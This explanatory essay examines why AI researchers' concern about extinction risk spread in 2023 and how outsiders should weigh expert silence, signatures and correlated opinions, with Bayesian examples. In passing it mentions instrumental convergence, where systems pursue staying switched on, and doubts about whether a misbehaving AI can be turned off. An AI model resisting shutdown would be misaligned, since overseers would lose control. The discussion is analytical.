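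Stuart Russell differs from the other early cases because he was worried without expecting AI soon, as his answer to Etzioni's poll showed. His 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig already had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded. In 2015 he was telling colleagues about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, was irritated by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking. Russell told The New Yorker that the story showed breakthroughs "can happen overnight". He also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had shown that the dangers Bostrom described weren't real.

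Russell's view shows that people can consider how dangerous advanced AI would be separately from when it will arrive. Others in 2015 dismissed the risk because they thought AI was too far off. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told the magazine that it was ridiculous to discuss the subject so early because AI was "eons away". Researchers who reasoned like Feigenbaum had never worked out how dangerous AI would be if it were built, so they had to begin working that out when its expected arrival came closer.

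### People who didn't move, and people who moved the other way

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same line of research and saw the same AI systems appear, but LeCun was not persuaded. He put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1% in a 2023 post cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He has argued that language models lack much of what makes people intelligent, such as an understanding of the physical world, and that engineers can build safe objectives into the systems that eventually replace language models. On this view, GPT-4 was impressive but was little evidence of when human-level AI would arrive, so he had no reason to change his estimate.

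Melanie Mitchell, the former student who recorded Hofstadter's terror, also kept her position. In October 2019 The New York Times published her article "We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'" At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI does not pose an existential threat. Her case was partly that intelligence can't be separated from common sense in the way stories about runaway machines require. This is an argument about conditional risk, and new language models don't refute it.

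Whether a new system counts as evidence depends on what a person thinks it is doing. In October 2014, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that machines would not be able to describe the content of an image for at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a program that could. Poggio told The New Yorker that the program only made automatic associations and didn't understand what it saw. But he added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong. "How do you decide?" he asked. LeCun and Hinton might have answered that question differently about ChatGPT.

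Researchers can also change their minds about how soon advanced AI might arrive without becoming alarmed. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said in 2015 that he no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge, but he did not say that this frightened him.

Prominent researchers who say they used to fear extinction from AI and no longer do are harder to find. The average probability that survey respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell between 2022 and 2023, and although different people answered each time, it would be odd if nobody had become less worried. But a researcher whose estimate drops from 10% to 4% has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to report it.

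### How far to trust a conversion story

People often misremember what they used to think, but old records show that Hinton's memory is fairly accurate. He now says his horizon used to be 30 to 50 years. In 2015 he said 2070 at the earliest, which was 55 years away, and in 2023 he told The New York Times that he had thought "30 to 50 years or even longer". However, his account of a sudden switch leaves out that he was already gloomy about control, so a reader who knew only the 2023 interviews could easily think that he had gone from calm to alarm.

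Motives are harder to check. Someone who turns against his own work is more persuasive than someone who always disliked it, so a campaigner has some reason to emphasise the conversion. Saying he changed his mind can also reduce his responsibility for past work, because a person who didn't know about a danger can't be blamed for ignoring it. Hinton's two statements differ on this point. In 2015, when Bostrom asked why he was doing the research if he expected governments to abuse it, he said that he could give "the usual arguments" but that the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In 2023 he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

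He also gave up a senior job at Google after changing his mind, and said publicly that he regretted his life's work. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), he recalled that most people in AI and computer science once thought neural networks were "nonsense". He kept working on them for decades anyway, so he seems unlikely to have simply imitated others in 2023.

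Hinton's current statements are a different matter because he has taken on a public role. In a 2026 documentary, he says his reputation has made him a spokesman and he feels a duty to make full use of it, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. In the same article, he denies being a doomer and says AI could lead to a wonderful future. The motives of people on the other side deserve the same scrutiny. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has said there is a 0% chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 and has called Hinton's figures unscientific. Hinton replied that Huang wants to sell more chips.

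The biggest problem with these stories is that we hear mainly from famous researchers who became more worried. Suppose that of 20,000 AI researchers, 2% became much more worried in 2023 and 3% became much less worried. The field as a whole would be calmer, but 400 people would be newly alarmed, and the few famous ones would be widely covered in the press. The cases of Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter are therefore good evidence that some researchers really changed their minds and gave new systems as the reason, but poor evidence of how many others did.

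### Whether arguments alone can change minds

In these stories, the new AI systems appeared years after the arguments did. But if arguments alone can change researchers' beliefs, a series of famous warnings might have done so without any new evidence about AI. Two small studies have tested the effect of arguments.

For a 2025 survey, Severin Field also asked 111 respondents how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety. One of these was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63% had at most heard of the term. (Field writes in the summary that 21% had "heard of" it, which understates how many had.) By contrast, nobody was unfamiliar with machine learning algorithms.

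People who knew less about these ideas tended to be less worried. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

The data can't show that reading about safety changes people's minds, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about it. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, who distort the comparison because they overwhelmingly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off. About 25 people in the survey knew about scalable oversight. If all ten safety researchers were among them and none agreed with that idea, then four of the other fifteen did, or 27%. Leaving out the safety researchers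 would then shrink the gap between people who knew about scalable oversight and those who didn't from 26 percentage points to 14.

Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage was by Russell, one was a warning about other technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance.

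Field sees this as a sign that people hold fairly fixed worldviews. He may be right, but the experiment was too small to tell. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Even if people answered quite consistently before and after, the experiment could not have reliably detected a difference between two passages of less than about half a point on the five-point scale. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of whether people's views can change. Gates's interviews, which were full conversations, seem to have had more effect.

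The other study measured the effect of a longer argument. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience questioned him for another 13. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 of the roughly 180 people there answered the same questions before and after. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

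| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense, because people who already know an argument have nothing to learn from hearing it again. The two self-described experts who became less worried are among the few recorded cases of movement in that direction. Kestin and Soares suggest that they may have been persuaded by Kestin's question about whether systems trained on human writing might understand human values better than older kinds of AI would. But two people are too few to support an explanation, and they called themselves experts in an audience that mostly worked outside academia or had retired.

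Several things could have inflated the effect. Soares gave the talk and also helped report the results, and an audience that has just heard a passionate talk may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand, so people surprised by the talk might have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have before it. Kestin and Soares did not ask again later, so we don't know whether the new estimates lasted.

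The study also measured agreement with the May 2023 statement. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 43% put that risk below 40%, so at least 36% did both. People with very different estimates agreed with the statement, as its organisers had intended.

Many researchers in 2023 were closer to Kestin's newcomers than to his experts in their familiarity with AI risk. Only 41% of the researchers Gates interviewed a year earlier had heard of AI alignment. If researchers in 2023 had responded to that spring's warnings as the Harvard newcomers responded to Soares's lecture, their estimates should have risen by October, but the median stayed at 5% and the average fell. Perhaps headlines have far less effect than an hour-long lecture, or people who choose to attend such a lecture are easier to persuade. The effect of the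 warnings may also have worn off by October.

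## What the spread of concern tells an outsider about the risk

Most people outside the field who heard the warnings of 2023 couldn't judge the arguments for themselves. They could only see that a view once treated as fringe had become respectable to state, a change called normalization. How much this should have worried them depends on why it happened and on what they already knew. For example, three outsiders might know different amounts. A newspaper reader knows only what the press reported. A survey reader has also followed the AI Impacts results since 2016. An engineer has used the new models, read the arguments about safety and formed her own view of both.

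### What an expert's silence is worth

Before 2023, a newspaper reader would rarely have heard an AI researcher mention extinction, and might have concluded that researchers weren't worried about it. This kind of reasoning is often correct. An opinion piece in the Illinois Times gives the example that a fan who fears a team will trade its star player can reasonably take a lack of news as a sign that it hasn't. But the writer also had a friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen a great deal in twenty years, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but while reporters cover a trade within hours, they wrote little about this improvement because it was slow and there was no particular day to report it.

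The philosopher Elliott Sober uses the Law of Likelihood to examine the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence", according to an abstract in Secular Frontier's reading list *The Argument from Silence* (2012). Under this law, an observation favours whichever claim made it more probable. The likelihood ratio, one probability divided by the other, measures how strongly the observation favours it.

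Suppose that an unworried expert never warns anyone about AI, and that a worried one does so with probability 0.9. The worried expert is then silent with probability 0.1, so silence is 10 times as likely from an unworried expert as from a worried one. Now suppose that speaking could damage a worried expert's reputation, and that she does it with probability 0.1. She is silent with probability 0.9, so the ratio falls to 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, and silence is almost no evidence of whether an expert is worried.

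But the newspaper reader wants to know about AI, and knowing one expert's state of mind is only a step towards that. Suppose half of experts would be worried if the danger were serious, and a tenth would be if it weren't. This gives the following ratios.

| Chance that a worried expert speaks | One silence favours "she isn't worried" by | One silence favours "the danger isn't serious" by | Twenty silences, if each expert decides separately |
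|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | about 24,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | about 110 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

If speaking were easy, the silence of a whole field would be overwhelming evidence that the danger wasn't serious, but if speaking were hard, even the silence of twenty experts would be weak evidence. The last column also assumes that experts decide independently whether to speak. If they are waiting for each other, the silence of a hundred experts is not much stronger evidence than the silence of one.

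Few worried researchers signed anything even in 2023, when the subject had become respectable. If every signatory of the May statement had been on the survey's list of authors, they would still have made up fewer than 5% of the authors who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Not signing was therefore very weak evidence that a researcher wasn't worried, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05 to 1. Most of the worried researchers had probably never seen the statement before it came out.

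Silence means more when a person would have liked to speak. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* suggests that it often comes from a conflict between what someone wants an audience to believe and limits on what they can say, such as the need to be accurate. A chemical firm's managers want to call their product harmless, so if they never do, we can guess that they don't believe it is. Worried AI researchers before 2023 were more likely held back by embarrassment than by the need to be accurate, so their silence did not imply disbelief. The inference from silence to disbelief works better for AI executives, who would gain by promising that their systems are safe.

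The newspaper reader may have made a related mistake by discounting the idea because it sounded strange. Suppose she heard the argument that AI could kill everyone and, on its merits, would have given it a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. But she heard no serious people making the argument, took that as evidence against it, and divided the odds by ten. That left her at 1 to 90, or about 1%. If worried experts rarely spoke publicly, she should have divided by only 1.1, which would have left her at about 9%.

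When she discovers in 2023 that many researchers had been worried for years, she ought to raise her estimate back to 9% to correct her error, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. She also learns that a fair number of experts are worried, which may be a reason to go higher, but she could have learned that earlier. AI Impacts says its first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

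Someone who had read the surveys never needed to infer researchers' views from their public silence. In 2022 she already knew that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If worried researchers now only felt safer speaking publicly, she learned little from the May statement beyond some of their names. It did help answer whether people who write 5% or 10% on a form mean it. Several hundred people staked their reputations on the claim that the risk deserved attention, so at least some of them did.

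All of this applies only to researchers who were concealing concern. Judging by Gates's interviews, many others had never thought about the subject, so their silence was also weak evidence that the risk was low.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Hinton and Bengio say that new systems changed their minds. If that is what happened across the field, an outsider's main danger is counting those systems as evidence more than once. Suppose a test result is four times as likely if powerful AI is near than if it is far off. Ten experts see the result, and each goes from 50% to 80% confident that powerful AI is near and tells a reporter. A newspaper reader who also starts at even odds and treats the experts as ten separate pieces of evidence will multiply her odds by four ten times, reaching about a million to one. Her odds should be 4 to 1, because all ten experts are responding to the same test.

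The engineer has already seen the result and is 80% confident, so ten experts who agree with her should hardly move her. They can still help in two ways. One is to check that she read the test correctly. If she is only 80% sure that she understood it, and she would learn nothing from a misread test, her odds should be about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. If ten competent people read it the same way, she can go up to 80%, a gain of three points that leaves her far short of a million to one.

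Some experts have also seen things the engineer hasn't. Employees of the leading laboratories use models months before the public does, and an employee who becomes alarmed may be reacting to an unreleased model. The engineer should give that person's concern extra weight, and she can often tell when to do so by asking what prompted it. Anyone can examine Hinton's argument about copies of a model pooling what they learn, for example, so once she has examined it, the fact that it changed his mind adds little evidence.

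*Combining Overlapping Information*, a management-science paper on this problem, considers a decision maker who has to combine the opinions of experts with shared information. Experts share a starting point as well as evidence, and it is easy to count that twice too. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, gives the rule for experts whose evidence is otherwise separate. In log odds (the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which separate pieces of evidence add up), the combined opinion is

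L = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₀) + …

where L₀ is the shared starting point and L₁, L₂ and so on are the experts' opinions. Each expert contributes only the distance that she has moved.

Suppose two researchers with separate evidence both put the risk at 10%. If they both started at 5%, each has found a reason to worry, and the combined estimate is 19%. If they started at 10%, neither's evidence has changed their estimate, and the combined estimate stays at 10%. If they started at 20%, each has found some reassurance, and the combined estimate drops to 5%. The 10% median from December 2024 could therefore be alarming or comforting, depending on what respondents would have thought before they knew anything about AI, which the survey didn't measure.

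### What the 350th signature adds

The newspaper reader may also be impressed by how many experts agree. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether a novice should side with whichever view has more experts behind it. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. A listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, even though each of them is right exactly as often as he is. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people who got it from the same source is no better evidence than hearing it once.

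Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first expert believes it and Y the event that the second does. Then

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The first bracket measures the evidence from the first expert's opinion alone, and the second measures the evidence a second expert's opinion adds. If the second expert is a blind follower, they believe whatever the first expert believes, whether or not it is true, so the second bracket is 1 divided by 1 and their opinion adds no evidence.

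A follower's agreement can be worthless as evidence even if she doesn't follow blindly. Suppose she sides with the first expert only 40% of the time, whether he is right or wrong. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that he is right by 0.4/0.4, or 1, which leaves them unchanged. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower's agreement supports the expert's view only if she is more likely to agree when he is right than when he is wrong. If she agrees 90% of the time when he is right and 60% when he is wrong, her agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5.

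Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. She may have reached her view separately, like another eyewitness or a scientist who ran her own experiment. Or she may have started from the first expert's reasons, looked for objections he hadn't considered, and found that they failed. Goldman thinks a novice can often presume some independence among scientists, because they criticise each other's work. But he would not settle a question that divides experts by counting how many are on each side, since a small group of careful people who think separately can outweigh a large one.

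Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, has argued that even dependent opinions usually count. Barnett explains her argument in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam. A cheating student looks at the answers of three equally good classmates. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another, which Chad copied from Beth. Lackey argues that whether Chad's answer adds support to Beth's depends on how he copied it. If he looked for mistakes first, Beth's answer has passed a check that Anna's never had. If he checked only that Beth is usually right, his copying is some evidence that she is. If he copied blindly, Lackey agrees that he adds nothing, but she attributes this to his irrationality, not his dependence on Beth.

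Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies or is irrational. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how the birds strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. Dawn judges by head movements, which work equally well. When a chicken walks by, the millions call it male and Dawn calls it female. If nobody ever misapplies either method, the chicken is equally likely to be male or female, because the millions were bound to give the same answer. Barnett concludes that the value of agreement depends on whether an outsider could have predicted it. If Chad sometimes corrects Beth's mistakes, his agreement with her was not certain, so it provides some evidence.

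*When experts disagree* (2006) also rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule, and applies the criticism to rumours. This makes some sense, because someone who passes on a rumour could usually have kept it to themselves, so hearing it again may show that one more person found it plausible.

The three philosophical positions are closer in practice than they sound. Lackey and Goldman would both want to know whether the people who signed after Hinton had looked for flaws in his argument, and Barnett would want to know whether they might have refused. Some might have, since LeCun did refuse. But if people signed mainly because Hinton is usually right, as Chad copied Beth after checking her record, they gave the newspaper reader a reason to trust Hinton, and she already had plenty, including his Turing Award.

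#### How many independent experts a crowd is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much a group of dependent sources is worth. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ, the group is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 350 signatories and a correlation of 0.5, that is 350 divided by 175.5, or about 2.

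| Experts | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 350 | 78 | 9.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,324 | 93 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

However many experts join, the total can never exceed 1/ρ, as Kahn points out. At a correlation of 0.5, the last 340 signatures on a list of 350 add less than a fifth of an independent expert. One more person whose errors have nothing to do with theirs would add a whole one. (1,324 is the number of laboratory employees who had signed the letter of July 2026 by 2 August.)

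In an example from Kahn, two experts start from a 50% probability that an event will happen, and one raises it to 70% and the other to 80%. If they share almost all their evidence, the combined forecast is about 75%. If they share none, it is 88%, higher than either expert's forecast, because each has found a separate reason to expect the event.

We can only guess at the correlation for AI researchers, because the formula needs the correlation between their errors, and nobody knows yet who is wrong. Other fields suggest it could be high. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites an experiment in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine each used the same five facts to forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make the 13 about as informative as 1.6 independent forecasters. Other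 studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

These figures are too high to use in the formula, because good forecasters also agree because they are right. Barnett notes that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met. With a lower correlation, the signatories would count as a larger number of independent experts. Some pairs of signatories were also closer than others. If the signatories came from ten laboratories of 35 people each, with a correlation of 0.9 inside each laboratory and 0.1 between laboratories, they would count as between five and six independent experts.

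Experts' errors can be correlated even when the experts don't imitate each other. Broomell and Budescu modeled experts who never speak to each other, and found that their agreement depended most on how far the pieces of evidence they used pointed the same way. Researchers with similar training who were all looking at GPT-4 would tend to be wrong together even if each made up her own mind. So the discount also applies if new evidence, rather than imitation, drove the spread of concern.

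The same discount applies to surveys. With 2,778 respondents, AI Impacts can measure what AI researchers think quite precisely. But if the researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, all their answers together contain only as much information about AI as the answers of two independent experts. Surveying more researchers would measure their opinions more precisely without reducing the uncertainty about AI.

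The discount is easier to estimate when experts explain their reasoning. For forecasters who speak in turn without giving reasons, *Tell Me Why* (2025) arrives at the same formula for weighting each one's evidence. It treats forecasters who do give reasons as a separate case. The May 2023 statement was 22 words long and gave no reasons, so a reader couldn't tell which signatories had reasons of their own and which had borrowed someone else's. Bengio's essays that summer were more useful to an outsider than his signature because they explained his reasoning.

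### Familiar opinions that reach a new audience

Suppose instead that hardly anybody changed their mind, and the press began to quote people it had ignored. Barnett's test is easy to apply here. Anyone who had followed Stuart Russell since his argument with Etzioni could have predicted that he would sign, so they learned nothing from his signature. A newspaper reader who was surprised by it should give it some weight, but as an opinion Russell had held for years, not as a sign that something had happened to AI in 2023.

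She should also consider how she came to hear of these people. If 5% of the 20,000 authors on AI Impacts' list were worried, organisers would have 1,000 people to ask for a signature, and if half were worried, they would have 10,000. They could find 350 in either case, so she can learn very little from the number of signatures about how common worry is in the field. Similarly, a reporter who needs one worried professor for a story will find one whether the risk is high or low.

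The number of worried experts becomes informative when the group is chosen before counting. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for deep learning, and two of the three signed. If half of all such experts were worried, the chance that at least two of the three would be worried is 50%. If 5% were, the chance is less than 1%, so the result favours the 50% figure over the 5% figure by about 70 to 1. That ratio overstates the evidence, because the three men had known each other's work and views for decades, and because anyone looking for an impressive group afterwards can usually find one.

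The four explanations lead to different advice for each outsider.

| Why the warnings spread | Newspaper reader | Survey reader | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers felt safer speaking | Stop marking the idea down as strange, and take in what the surveys had found | Learn who some of the worried people are | Change little, unless she had rejected the arguments for being unpopular |
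| New systems changed their minds | Count the new systems once, relying on the experts to interpret them | Check in the next round how many people the systems convinced | Use the experts as a check, and ask what they have seen that she hasn't |
| People imitated each other or gave in to pressure | Listen to the first few and mostly ignore the rest | Be wary of any later rise in the median | Change nothing |
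| The press quoted different people | Take in opinions that she had missed | Change nothing | Change nothing |

The newspaper reader has the most to learn in every row because she knew the least. Even a historic shift in experts' publicly stated opinions should hardly affect the engineer's estimate, because she had already examined most of what they could tell her. But she may overrate her understanding of the evidence, in which case she should respond more like the newspaper reader.

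### Whether AI experts can forecast extinction at all

Every calculation so far has assumed that experts are more likely to worry when the danger is real. The first table had half of experts worried if the danger was serious and a tenth if it wasn't. If the two shares were the same, all the ratios for the danger would be 1 to 1, and an outsider could learn nothing about AI from experts' silence or alarm. Goldman gives the example of a man with his eyes closed who believes someone's description of the passing cars, then opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

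In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters lack both the past cases and the theory that could justify a probability. Insurers can use past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of people losing control of superintelligence. Some people have used animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution instead, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is useful for estimating that risk. Astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids partly with physics, which lets them work out how often large ones hit the Earth from how often small ones do, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

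The third way is to point to a good track record, but they argue that a track record can't show enough about rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a probability below 1%. She will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. On ordinary questions, though, their forecasts are nearly identical. Telling with confidence which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a standard scoring method, and about a trillion with another common one.

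Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why estimates may be too high. People often go into AI because they believe it can change the world, which makes it easier to believe that it could end the world. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can be a way to show commitment. Combining forecasts doesn't help if the forecasters share a bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' guesses.

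AI experts' estimates of the risk vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts spent months trying to persuade each other, and at the end a quarter of them put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The blogger Richard Hanania points to a similar spread in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He writes that an outsider can usually trust a consensus, but that AI researchers don't have one.

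In her reply for AI Impacts, Katja Grace agrees that the figures are rough and that nobody should act on the exact numbers. But she thinks they are enough to disprove the claim that nobody in AI is worried. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on its benefits and harms. She would rather base that bet on the guesses of many well-informed people than on those of whoever happens to be in charge.

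In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) accepts that there is little empirical evidence and that experts' judgement may be the best evidence available. But he says policymakers don't have to ask for that judgement as a probability, and he suggests other ways to describe uncertainty.

If experts can't forecast extinction, their reassurance is worthless too. A reader named Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which also appeared on AI Snake Oil. If forecasts are so unreliable, he asked, how can they be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk? Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of proof is on people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a reasonable rule for governments, but it doesn't help an outsider who only wants to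 know what to believe, and who before 2023 had taken comfort from experts who thought catastrophe unlikely.

The objection also applies to some parts of an expert's opinion more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because those come true or fail often enough to show who is good at making them. So experts can earn some trust on when capable AI will arrive. On how dangerous it will be, the most valuable thing AI researchers can offer may be a report on whether anyone knows how to control a system more capable than its makers, rather than a forecast. They are well placed to give that report, just as a bridge engineer who can't put a probability on a collapse can still report that nobody has inspected the foundations.

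Forecasts could also mislead outsiders even if the forecasters were skilled. A commenter on Hanania's post points out that some people must give low estimates because they expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. Their low estimates don't mean that restrictions are unnecessary. Even a perfect forecaster might put the risk at 1% with precautions and 20% without them, and most surveys don't ask which case the respondent is assuming.

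### When concern goes out of fashion

A worry can go out of fashion as well as come into it, and the same rules apply in both cases. In the silence example, we assumed that an unworried expert never warns anyone, so every warning would prove that the expert was worried. In practice, some people sign statements because their colleagues do. The figures below are invented, but they allow for this.

| Climate of opinion | Worried expert warns | Unworried expert warns | A warning favours "worried" by | Silence favours "not worried" by |
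|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern is embarrassing | 10% | 0.5% | 20 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Concern is fashionable | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Concern is going out of fashion | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

A warning is better evidence of a researcher's concern when it was hard to give, and silence is better evidence of a lack of concern when speaking up would have been easy. So a researcher who spoke of extinction in 2010 gave better evidence of her concern than one who did so in June 2023. For the same reason, a young researcher who called the idea nonsense in June 2023 gave better evidence of her doubt than one who had done so in 2010.

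If public warnings did fade in 2024, the newspaper reader could have taken this as a sign that experts were less worried. But if company heads had more to lose by speaking, their silence was poor evidence of that. The survey reader could not have checked until September 2026, when AI Impacts published the higher median from December 2024.

Concern could also fade for a good reason, for example if researchers found a reliable way to check what an AI system is trying to do. The engineer could read about the method and lower her estimate, but she should not lower it again each time an expert says he is relieved. If the experts were copying a famous colleague who had recanted, 350 of them would provide about as much evidence as two. She should give the most weight to people who say they are no longer worried even though their jobs and friendships depend on being worried.

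An outsider can test her consistency by imagining the change in reverse. If she raised her estimate of the risk from 5% to 7% because 350 experts signed a statement, she should lower it by about two points if the same experts said, just as publicly, that they had been wrong. She should lower it by much less if they only stopped talking about the risk. If she would dismiss their retraction as fashion, she should ask whether fashion also influenced them when they signed.
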